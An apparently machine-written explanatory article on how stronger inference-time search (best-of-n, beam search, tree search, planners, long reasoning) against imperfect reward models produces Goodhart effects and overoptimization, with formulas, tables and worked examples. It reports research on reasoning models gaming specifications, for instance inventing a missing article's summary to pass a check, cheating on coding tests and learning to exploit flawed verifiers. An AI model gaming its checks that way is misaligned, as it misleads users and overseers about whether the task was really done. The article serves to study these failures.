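# Optimization strength at inference time and Goodhart effects

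## What it means to search harder against an imperfect score

Inference-time search means using extra computation when running a trained model to find an output that gets a high score. The score comes from a program or a second model, and it only approximates what people want from the output. Goodhart effects are the failures that arise when someone optimizes such an approximation so hard that it stops tracking what it approximates. Developers use inference-time search to get better answers from language models and to plan robots' movements, so it matters whether more search makes these failures more likely.

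Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot is a language model that generates text by sampling, so the same request produces a different letter each time. The operator can send the tenant the first letter, or have the model write 100 and send the best. Reading 100 letters would take too long, so the operator uses a reward model to choose. This second network is trained on people's comparisons between answers, and it gives each letter a score that predicts which one people would prefer. The reward model has no influence if there is only one letter, but with 100 the tenant gets the one with the highest score, which is probably better than a random one if the reward model is roughly right.

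But suppose the reward model gives a little too much credit for length, because longer answers tended to be better in its training data. With a single draw, this flaw has no effect on which letter is chosen. The highest-scoring of 100 letters will tend to be long, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 may be mostly padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as their example of such a flaw, and mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

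The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, which the search maximizes. The *true reward* is what the designers or users want, in this case a letter that gets the boiler fixed. Nobody can compute the true reward in general, so the search uses a proxy, and experimenters need a stand-in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, while others use mathematics problems with known answers. The *base distribution* gives the probability of each letter the chatbot might write without selection. *Best-of-n* draws n candidates from this distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

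*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same setup, in which the designer can sample from the model and see the proxy reward but never the true one. They attribute the danger to outputs in the tail of the distribution that the reward model badly overrates. A larger sample includes more of these outputs.

### What "more search" means

Optimization strength is a loose name for how hard a search pushes on the proxy. How to turn it up depends on the method.

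In best-of-n, searching harder means increasing n, the number of candidates. The candidates are independent, so a computer can generate them all at once. It uses the score only at the end, to choose among them.

Beam search applies the score after each step of a solution, so it needs a process reward model, which scores single steps. Such a model is one kind of *verifier*, a program or model that scores candidate answers or steps. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for mathematics problems. With 16 beams and a branching factor of 4, the program samples 16 possible first steps, keeps the 4 with the highest scores, and samples 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again. It repeats this until the solutions end or it reaches a limit, set at 40 rounds in that paper. More search means more beams, but the number of beams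 understates the selection pressure because the program selects again at every step. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) accordingly treats best-of-n as beam search with a depth of one. Snell and colleagues also tried a lookahead version, in which the program generates up to k further steps before scoring each step. This multiplies the computation by k + 1.

Tree search can return to a branch that it left earlier. Monte Carlo tree search, a common version, repeats a cycle of four steps, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The program picks a promising partial solution, adds a next step, plays the solution forward to see how it scores, and passes the score back up the branch to guide the next pick. More search means more cycles and a deeper tree. Programs for chess and Go rely on tree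 search, and a search that reaches the end of a game gets the true result because the rules determine who has won. A search over drafts of a letter to a landlord has no comparable rules for scoring the finished letter.

A planner searches over actions using a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that starts with a random sequence of actions, runs it through the world model, measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance. After a set number of iterations, the robot carries out the first few actions, observes where it ended up, and plans again. More search can mean more iterations, more candidate sequences or a longer *planning horizon*, the number of future steps the planner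 simulates. The planner's score can be wrong because the goal poorly represents what people want, or because the prediction is false even though the goal is fine. Agrawal and colleagues measure the second error as the distance to the goal in the simulator minus the distance in the world model.

Long reasoning fits the pattern least well. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and searching more means writing more tokens (fragments of words) or using a higher "effort" setting. The model may try several approaches and drop the bad ones, but often no separate verifier picks the winner. The model's aim comes from its instructions, from feedback such as test results, or from habits it acquired in training. Researchers therefore study what the model does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts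 an action as *specification gaming* if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the stated evaluation. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to summarize a set of articles, one of which is missing. The automatic check looks only at whether every answer is there and in the right format, so a model can pass by inventing the missing article's summary.

A common measure of search strength for methods that sample from a model is *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the base distribution. Selection makes each output more or less likely by some ratio, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the search might return, in units called nats. Zero means that selection changed nothing. Keeping the best of n candidates gives a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n. For 100 candidates,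 this is about 3.6 nats, so a typical winner is about 37 times more likely than it was in the base distribution. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching only about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare one method with another. Some changes to a model's outputs increase KL divergence without changing either the proxy reward or the gold reward it is meant to approximate, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. A planner that adjusts its actions step by step may have no natural base distribution from which to measure the divergence.

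### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions describe an outcome but don't explain what causes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and *New paper* (2018), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates each with basketball.

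Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the proxy tracking the goal. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.

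Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization raises a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, playing basketball does not make a person taller, even though basketball skill correlates with height.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own, who knows the proxy and exploits it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

The tenant's letter could suffer from more than one of these. Random error in the scores makes the winner look better than it is, which is a regressional failure, and padding that no letter in the reward model's training data contained is an extremal one. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for cases in which someone intervenes in the system. By that definition, best-of-n should mainly show regressional and extremal failures because it only selects, while a planner whose actions change its surroundings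 can also show causal ones. An adversarial failure would be a letter written to manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models strong enough to do it.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that implement adversarial strategies, even without an outside adversary. They also suggest, as a rough generalization without measurements, that the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If this holds, a clean result from a weak search is poor evidence about a strong one, because the worse failures tend to appear only under stronger optimization.

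### When the true reward lags and when it falls

Goodhart's law covers two outcomes that call for different responses. One is a *shortfall*, in which the true reward rises less than the proxy reward. Suppose that true quality and scoring error vary equally among the candidate letters, are independent, and both follow a bell curve. A letter that scores 2 points above average will then be, on average, 1 point better than average. If a harder search finds a letter that scores 4 points above average, the expected gain is 2 points. The score overstates the expected improvement by a factor of two in both cases, but the harder search still finds a better letter on average.

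*Overoptimization* is the range in which more search still raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the typical shape on grade-school mathematics problems, where best-of-n accuracy first rises with the number of candidates and then falls. The well-behaved noise described in the last paragraph cannot produce that curve. Gao and colleagues note that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect in their own experiments, the gold reward would, under the same assumptions, always rise with the proxy. It did not, and they attribute this mainly to extremal Goodhart.

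The true reward can also go flat, which is a case between the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Experimental papers do not always make this distinction in their definitions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots that choose among sampled bursts of movement, counts it as a clear case of reward hacking when more candidates raise the proxy reward but not the true reward, so a plateau qualifies as well as a drop.

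A shortfall is a reason to discount the score, and perhaps to ask whether the gain justifies the extra computation, while overoptimization is a reason to stop searching. Even after quality declines from its peak, the tenant may still have a better letter than a single draw would have given. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds a decline on some datasets and steady improvement on others, so whether quality declines depends on how the model, the scorer and the task fit together, and not on best-of-n alone.

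### Search at inference and optimization in training

All the methods above leave the model unchanged. A proxy reward can also be used earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers let a model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes inference-time search as distinct from training but closely related to RL, because both look for sequences with high reward.

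Best-of-n returns only outputs that the base model could have written anyway, if rarely, and turning it off restores the base distribution. RL changes the base distribution itself. Each update builds on the last, and the changes persist in later uses, even when nobody is scoring the outputs. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n and with the square of the number of training steps under RL without a KL penalty.

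Much of the evidence mixes the effects of training and search. A reasoning model that cheats on a coding test after long thought has usually been trained with RL on automatically graded tasks. The cheating may be a habit from that training, or the extra thinking may have uncovered it, or both. Isolating the effect of search requires comparing one fixed model at two inference budgets. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured both effects separately. In four pairs of open-weight models, the model gamed its specification between 32% and 170% more often after RL than before. Within the same model, high reasoning effort raised the rate compared with low effort in all six models they tested this way, but the error bars overlapped in three. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) also reports both effects. In that paper, gpt-5-mini took more shortcuts at higher effort, and training against a flawed verifier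 taught a model to exploit the flaw.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits that arise during RL training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation.

### Why the question divides LeCun and Bengio

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio disagree about whether to build AI that searches for ways to reach a goal. LeCun (2023) proposes systems that use a world model to find actions that minimize a task objective together with immutable guardrail objectives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that the computation an AI has for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions. They want a core system that explains the world and pursues no goals. If search does harm only above some strength that engineers can identify in advance, a planner that stays below it might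 address part of Bengio's worry and keep much of what LeCun wants.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such a limit exists. Mathematical theory shows which patterns of error make the true reward fall. Experiments in which the true reward is known, from a gold model or a checked answer, can trace the whole curve of true reward as the search grows. Studies of planners in learned world models compare the outcome the planner predicted with what happened in a simulator or on a robot. Behavioural tests of reasoning models come closest to the systems people use every day, but testers cannot see what score the model is maximizing, if it is maximizing one, and have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

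## Theory: when stronger selection lowers the true reward

Most of the theory of search against a flawed score concerns best-of-n, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Drawing more candidates favours outputs with a high proxy reward, by an amount that depends only on n. Whether this raises the true reward depends on how good those outputs really are, and therefore on the pattern of the scorer's errors.

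### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

We can rank every output the model could write by its proxy reward and let u be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at position u by the slope of u^n, which is n·u^(n−1). This factor is largest at the top, where it equals n, so no output becomes more than n times as likely. With 16 draws, the factor halfway up the ranking is about 0.0005.

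The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that win. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the winner's log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average position in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Once n is large, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-n therefore suits only small amounts of optimization. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates, and 10 nats is roughly where the true reward began to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarization.

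The divergence grows slowly partly because of how it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the base distribution instead of over the selected outputs. That version is n − 1 − log n, or about 992 nats for 1,000 candidates. It is this large because selection makes low-ranked outputs almost impossible.

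*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the scorer prefers one of them. More candidates make that answer nearly certain, but its probability can only double, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the same output rarely appears twice among the n candidates, which is a fair assumption for letters but not for multiple-choice answers.

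### Independent noise makes the winner disappoint

Suppose the proxy reward S is the true reward X plus noise Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues give the average true reward of an output with proxy reward s as

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. The bracket is how far the score lies above its average. The fraction is the share of that lead that is due to quality. It was one half in the earlier example, where quality and error varied equally.

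If a poor scorer's noise has four times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is one fifth. With 16 candidates, the winner's proxy reward is on average 3.9 standard deviations of the true reward above the mean, and its true reward is 0.8 above. With 1,000 candidates, these averages rise to 7.2 and 1.4. The gap grows from 3.2 to 5.8, but the average true reward never falls as the search draws more candidates, because the fraction is always positive. Gao and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for a normally distributed true reward with small, bounded noise of any shape.

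Correlation between the noise and the true reward does not by itself change this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two errors and goals vary together along a joint bell curve. Write a for the variance of the true reward, b for that of the error and c for their covariance, with all averages at zero. Among outputs scoring above a high threshold m, the average true reward is then about

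m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward. If it is positive, as it must be when the true reward varies more than the error, stronger selection keeps raising the true reward. If it is negative, stronger selection lowers the true reward, starting with the first extra candidate. Under a joint normal distribution, the true reward therefore cannot rise and then fall as selection gets stronger.

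Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outputs shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while the goal keeps improving. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. A weak correlation among the top candidates is therefore not evidence of overoptimization, because selection may still have produced a good output even if the scores barely predict which of those candidates is better.

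The true reward rises and then falls only if the errors follow some other pattern. Theorists have studied two in particular: occasional enormous errors, and errors concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A bell curve thins out faster and faster away from its centre. Of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that later became a conference paper, explains why this helps the search find good outputs. If errors follow a bell curve, an enormous error is so rare that a very high score more often comes from a fairly good output with a fairly lucky error than from error alone.

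An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. For example, if the chance is inversely proportional to the cube of the level, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and about half of those above 40 are also above 50. With errors like these, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error, and the output with that error is probably of ordinary quality.

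*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this as a theorem. It models optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward passes a threshold, which resembles best-of-n because the best of n draws is roughly a draw from the top 1/n. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, that the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense, and that the true reward has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true reward of the kept outputs returns to its value without selection. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound.

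When stronger selection brings the true reward back to its starting level, the true reward usually rises to a peak first. Mild selection raises it because a good output is more likely than a bad one to pass the threshold. When selection is extreme, the threshold is so high that an output needs an enormous error to pass it, and the modest difference between a good and a bad output hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed the same rise and fall for a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow a power law (the chance of an error above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size).

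As a rough rule for this setting, they also warned that selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14%, roughly the best of seven candidates, can be counterproductive even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal across all outputs. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule depends on the power-law error and would be far too strict for a scorer with bell-curve noise, but it shows that overall correlation is a poor guide to a proxy's accuracy at the top of the ranking.

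The number of candidates a test needs before the decline appears also depends on the tail. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 candidates and several error distributions. With bell-curve error, the true reward improved steadily. With an exponential tail, which is on the border between light and heavy, it levelled off without a real decline. The heavy-tailed cases used Student's t-distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has tails that get heavier as its degrees of freedom parameter decreases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward began to fall at all six levels of correlation in the simulation. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the paper's theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

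Selection with independent error cannot lower the average true reward below that of a random draw. A better output needs a smaller boost from the error to pass the threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. One commenter on the blog post therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", since doing no better than a random draw wastes computation but isn't a disaster. The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that a random draw from a very capable system might itself be dangerous.

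Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with training, where developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a model close to its base distribution. They showed that heavy tails can make this penalty ineffective. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, outputs that score above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A model that produced them one time in a thousand would gain more than a point of average proxy reward, at a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Shifting the average of a normal distribution by one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

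Best-of-n needs many candidates to take this shortcut. It multiplies an output's probability by at most n, so raising that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand takes about a million candidates. But a bounded reward, one of the remedies that Kwa and colleagues discuss for training, does not help with best-of-n. Squeezing every score onto a scale from 0 to 10 preserves the ranking, so the same candidate wins.

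### Errors that gather at the top of the ranking

The independence assumption is the most criticized part of this theory. Another commenter on the blog post argued that the failures people usually worry about, extremal ones, do not behave like independent random noise. These errors occur on particular outputs, and a search for high scores leads to those outputs.

Three types of output are enough to make the true reward rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose that 89% of the chatbot's letters to the landlord are ordinary, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0. Another 10% are good and score 1 on both. The remaining 1% are exploits, perhaps letters padded with impressive legal threats that the tenant cannot carry out. These have a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1.

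An exploit wins whenever at least one appears among the n candidates, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. An ordinary letter wins only if all n are ordinary, with probability 0.89^n. A good letter wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.99^n − 0.89^n. Subtracting the chance of an exploit from the chance of a good letter gives

expected true reward = 2(0.99^n) − 0.89^n − 1,

while the expected proxy reward is 2 − 0.99^n − 0.89^n.

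| Candidates (n) | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The proxy reward rises steadily as the number of candidates grows, but the true reward peaks at 17 candidates, barely above its value at 16. From 61 candidates onwards, the tenant would do better with a single random letter.

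By ordinary standards this is a decent scorer. It scores 99% of the letters exactly right, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.61. None of its errors is larger than 3, so they are not heavy-tailed. But they are all at the top of the ranking. Adding a candidate to a pool of n raises the probability of outputs in the top 1/(n + 1) of the ranking and lowers the probability of the rest. The second candidate raises the probability of outputs in the top half, which holds all the good letters. From the hundredth candidate on, each addition raises the probability of exploits only.

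Making the exploits rarer postpones the harm but does not remove it. If they make up one letter in 10,000 and ordinary letters replace the rest, the true reward peaks at about 60 candidates, close to its maximum of 1, and falls below the single-draw level only after about 6,000. With exploits a hundred times rarer, it takes about a hundred times as many candidates to do worse than a single draw, but the best number of candidates grows by less than a factor of four.

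KL divergence hides part of this because only a few nats separate the best result from a very bad one. Letters of the same type tie, so the divergence in the original example can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, which it reaches when every returned letter is an exploit. The divergence is about 1.5 nats at 16 candidates and 4.2 at 256.

One reason exploits can score higher than honest work is that the two compete for limited resources. Gao and colleagues point to a theoretical paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy leaves out some of the features people care about and improving any feature uses up a shared budget. An optimizer then moves resources from the omitted features to the measured ones. In a letter of fixed length, every sentence of legal bluster that raises the reward model's score takes the place of one describing the boiler. A commenter on the blog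 post thought the shared-budget assumption was too strong, because in real life improving one thing often helps another. This objection matters less near the limit of the budget, where most of the improvements that take nothing from other features have already been made.

The top-scoring outputs can also be bad simply because wrong answers' scores are more spread out than correct ones'. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The wrong answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Correct answers score higher on average, and choosing the better-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50%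 to about 59%. Above a score of 4, however, there are about 17 wrong answers for every correct one, so with enough candidates the winner is almost certainly wrong. Both distributions have light tails, so a large difference in spread is enough to cause this.

Kwa and colleagues describe an odder case. True reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes errors only on outputs with a true reward between -1 and 1, and those errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 8 then means either an output eight standard deviations above the mean or a mediocre one with an error of about 8, which is only four standard deviations for the error. The mediocre output is far more likely. However high the selection threshold, the average true reward of the selected outputs is no more than about 1. If the scorer made equally large errors on *every*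 output, that average would rise without limit as the threshold rose. Improving a scorer only on the best outputs can therefore make strong selection work less well.

When the error depends on the true reward, stronger selection can lower the true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which this happens even though the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true reward. In their example, the lower the true reward, the heavier the tail of the error. Strong selection favours whichever level of true reward has the most extreme errors, so here it picks outputs with ever lower true reward.

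Heavier-tailed errors do not always lower the true reward more, because which outputs have the errors can matter as much as how large the errors are. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly on outputs with a low true reward, and strong selection pushes the true reward towards its minimum. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter.

### How many times the curve can turn

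If the true reward rises and then falls as search gets stronger, an operator who has found the peak can stop looking only if there isn't another one later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states in Theorem 1 that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as search gets stronger, which would rule out a second peak.

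The theorem has three conditions. First, strengthening the search must multiply each output's probability by a factor that increases with the output's proxy rank. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with search strength must be continuous and must increase with the output's rank. Third, the true reward must be bounded and non-negative, though adding a constant can make any bounded reward non-negative. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Going from n₁ to a larger n₂ multiplies the probability of an output at proxy quantile u by (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), and the rate in the second condition is 1/n + log u, both of which increase with u. Khalaf and colleagues show that a variant with a random number of candidates also meets these two conditions.

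They distinguish four regimes, and link each to the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Regime | True reward as search grows | Slope at the bottom of the ranking | Slope at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Upward or flat | Upward or flat |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Upward | Downward |
| Reward "grokking" | Falls, then rises | Downward | Upward |
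| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Downward or flat | Downward or flat |

The slopes are only a rough guide. In the example of the three types of letter, the true reward is flat within each type, so both slopes are zero and don't reveal the reward hacking that is plain from the curve. A search also starts with one candidate, so if the true reward peaks low in the ranking, a single draw may already be past the turning point, and the operator will see only decline.

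The theorem as stated is also too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. This reward is bounded and non-negative, and best-of-n meets the other conditions. The expected true reward is 1 + 0.99^n − 0.5^n − 0.9999^n, which has two turning points. It rises from 0.49 with one candidate to 0.93 with six, drops to about 0.06 with 500, and rises again to 0.99 with 50,000. The proof relies on a rule that limits how often an average can change sign, but the rule requires a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with the strength of the search.

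A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If the average true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, then the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The three types of letter satisfy this condition, since the true reward goes from 0 up to 1 and then down to −1. A scorer with several kinds of flaw at different heights in the ranking might not satisfy it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw signs in a numerical calculation with heavy-tailed (log-normal) error that the goal improved, worsened and then improved beyond its first peak. They warn that the calculation may be unreliable and that the effect may disappear if the size of the error changes.

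Despite its name, Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem does not imply that every imperfect proxy gets hacked if the search is strong enough. One of its four regimes is monotonic improvement, which includes the case of independent bell-curve noise. At most, the theorem makes the general shape of the curve inevitable, and it does not determine where a peak lies. A scorer in the hacking regime could have its turning point at ten million candidates, far more than any operator would pay for.

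### Where real scorers lie

Finding out which of these cases applies to a real scorer requires measurement, and the top of the ranking is the hardest part to measure. Kwa and colleagues tried to find out whether the scores of open reward models have heavy tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short outputs from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, Starling's results were ambiguous, while a smaller reward model's scores were again close to a bell curve. The team also ran an algorithm that edits a string token by token to raise its score. The best string it found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and was so improbable under the chat model that it did not offer an easy way to get a high reward.

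These tests measured the distribution of scores, which is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Their results are also hard to reconcile with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, so that outputs with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They also think it possible that a stronger search would find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. Any of the three would make the true reward fall, so the decline alone is not enough to tell which is right.

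Theory can therefore show that a decline is possible and limit the shapes it can take, but the number of candidates at which it starts depends on the scorer's errors on rare outputs. Random checks are a poor way to find those errors. If one letter in 10,000 is an exploit, an operator who reads 300 random letters has a 97% chance of seeing none. Generating a very large pool and checking the highest-scoring letters would reveal the problem much sooner, provided that a person or a better scorer can tell which of them are good.

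## Experiments with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is easy to run, but its effect on the true reward is hard to measure. To find the point where quality starts to fall, an experimenter must judge the winning outputs at many values of n and on many prompts. The differences are small, so each estimate needs a large number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided the need for these comparisons by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

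### The gold-model design

In these experiments, the scores of one large reward model, the gold model, count as the true reward. A base model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair. Smaller reward models learn from these labels and serve as proxies. A proxy approximates the gold model in the way an ordinary reward model approximates human judgment, by generalizing from a limited number of judgments. Best-of-n then selects the answer that the proxy scores highest, and the gold model scores that answer.

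A single pool of answers is enough to estimate the whole curve. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation for a pool of N = 256. Sort the pool by proxy reward, with the lowest first. If someone draws n answers from the pool at random, the answer in position i has the highest proxy reward with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A pool of four answers, for example, contains six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. The expected true reward at n = 2 is therefore the average of the gold scores with weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Changing the weights gives the result for any other n up to the size of the pool, without generating another answer.

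### The law that Gao and colleagues found

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The base model, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, answered the kind of everyday instructions people give a chatbot. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team set aside a tenth of them to test the proxies.

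As n grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and R the average gain in gold reward over a single draw. The curve that fitted best-of-n was

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, and its height is α²/4β. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, this point can be extremely far away. If a proxy's peak is at 100 candidates, for example, the formula gives these values:

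| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 22% |

Under this law, the gain disappears only at about five million candidates, so overoptimization by best-of-n wastes a lot of computation before it does worse than no search at all. An operator who draws ten times too many candidates loses 8% of the possible gain, about the same as one who draws six times too few. This decline is much gentler than in the example with three types of letter, where drawing 61 or more candidates left the tenant worse off than drawing one.

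Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their results for up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats. They then tested it on new best-of-n results with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and it predicted them well. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the smallest samples gave muddled answers, and the best of 10 was "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000 candidates, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a much lower gold reward than "A sponge". With 30,000 candidates, the winner was an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold reward than "A sponge".

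Larger proxies had a lower β, so the peak was higher and came later. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, and the amount by which α falls below its slope measures the regressional shortfall. They attribute β, and therefore the decline, mostly to extremal failures.

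More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the constants changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. In this experiment, which covered only two sizes of base model, the safe amount of search depended much more on the proxy than on the model that wrote the answers.

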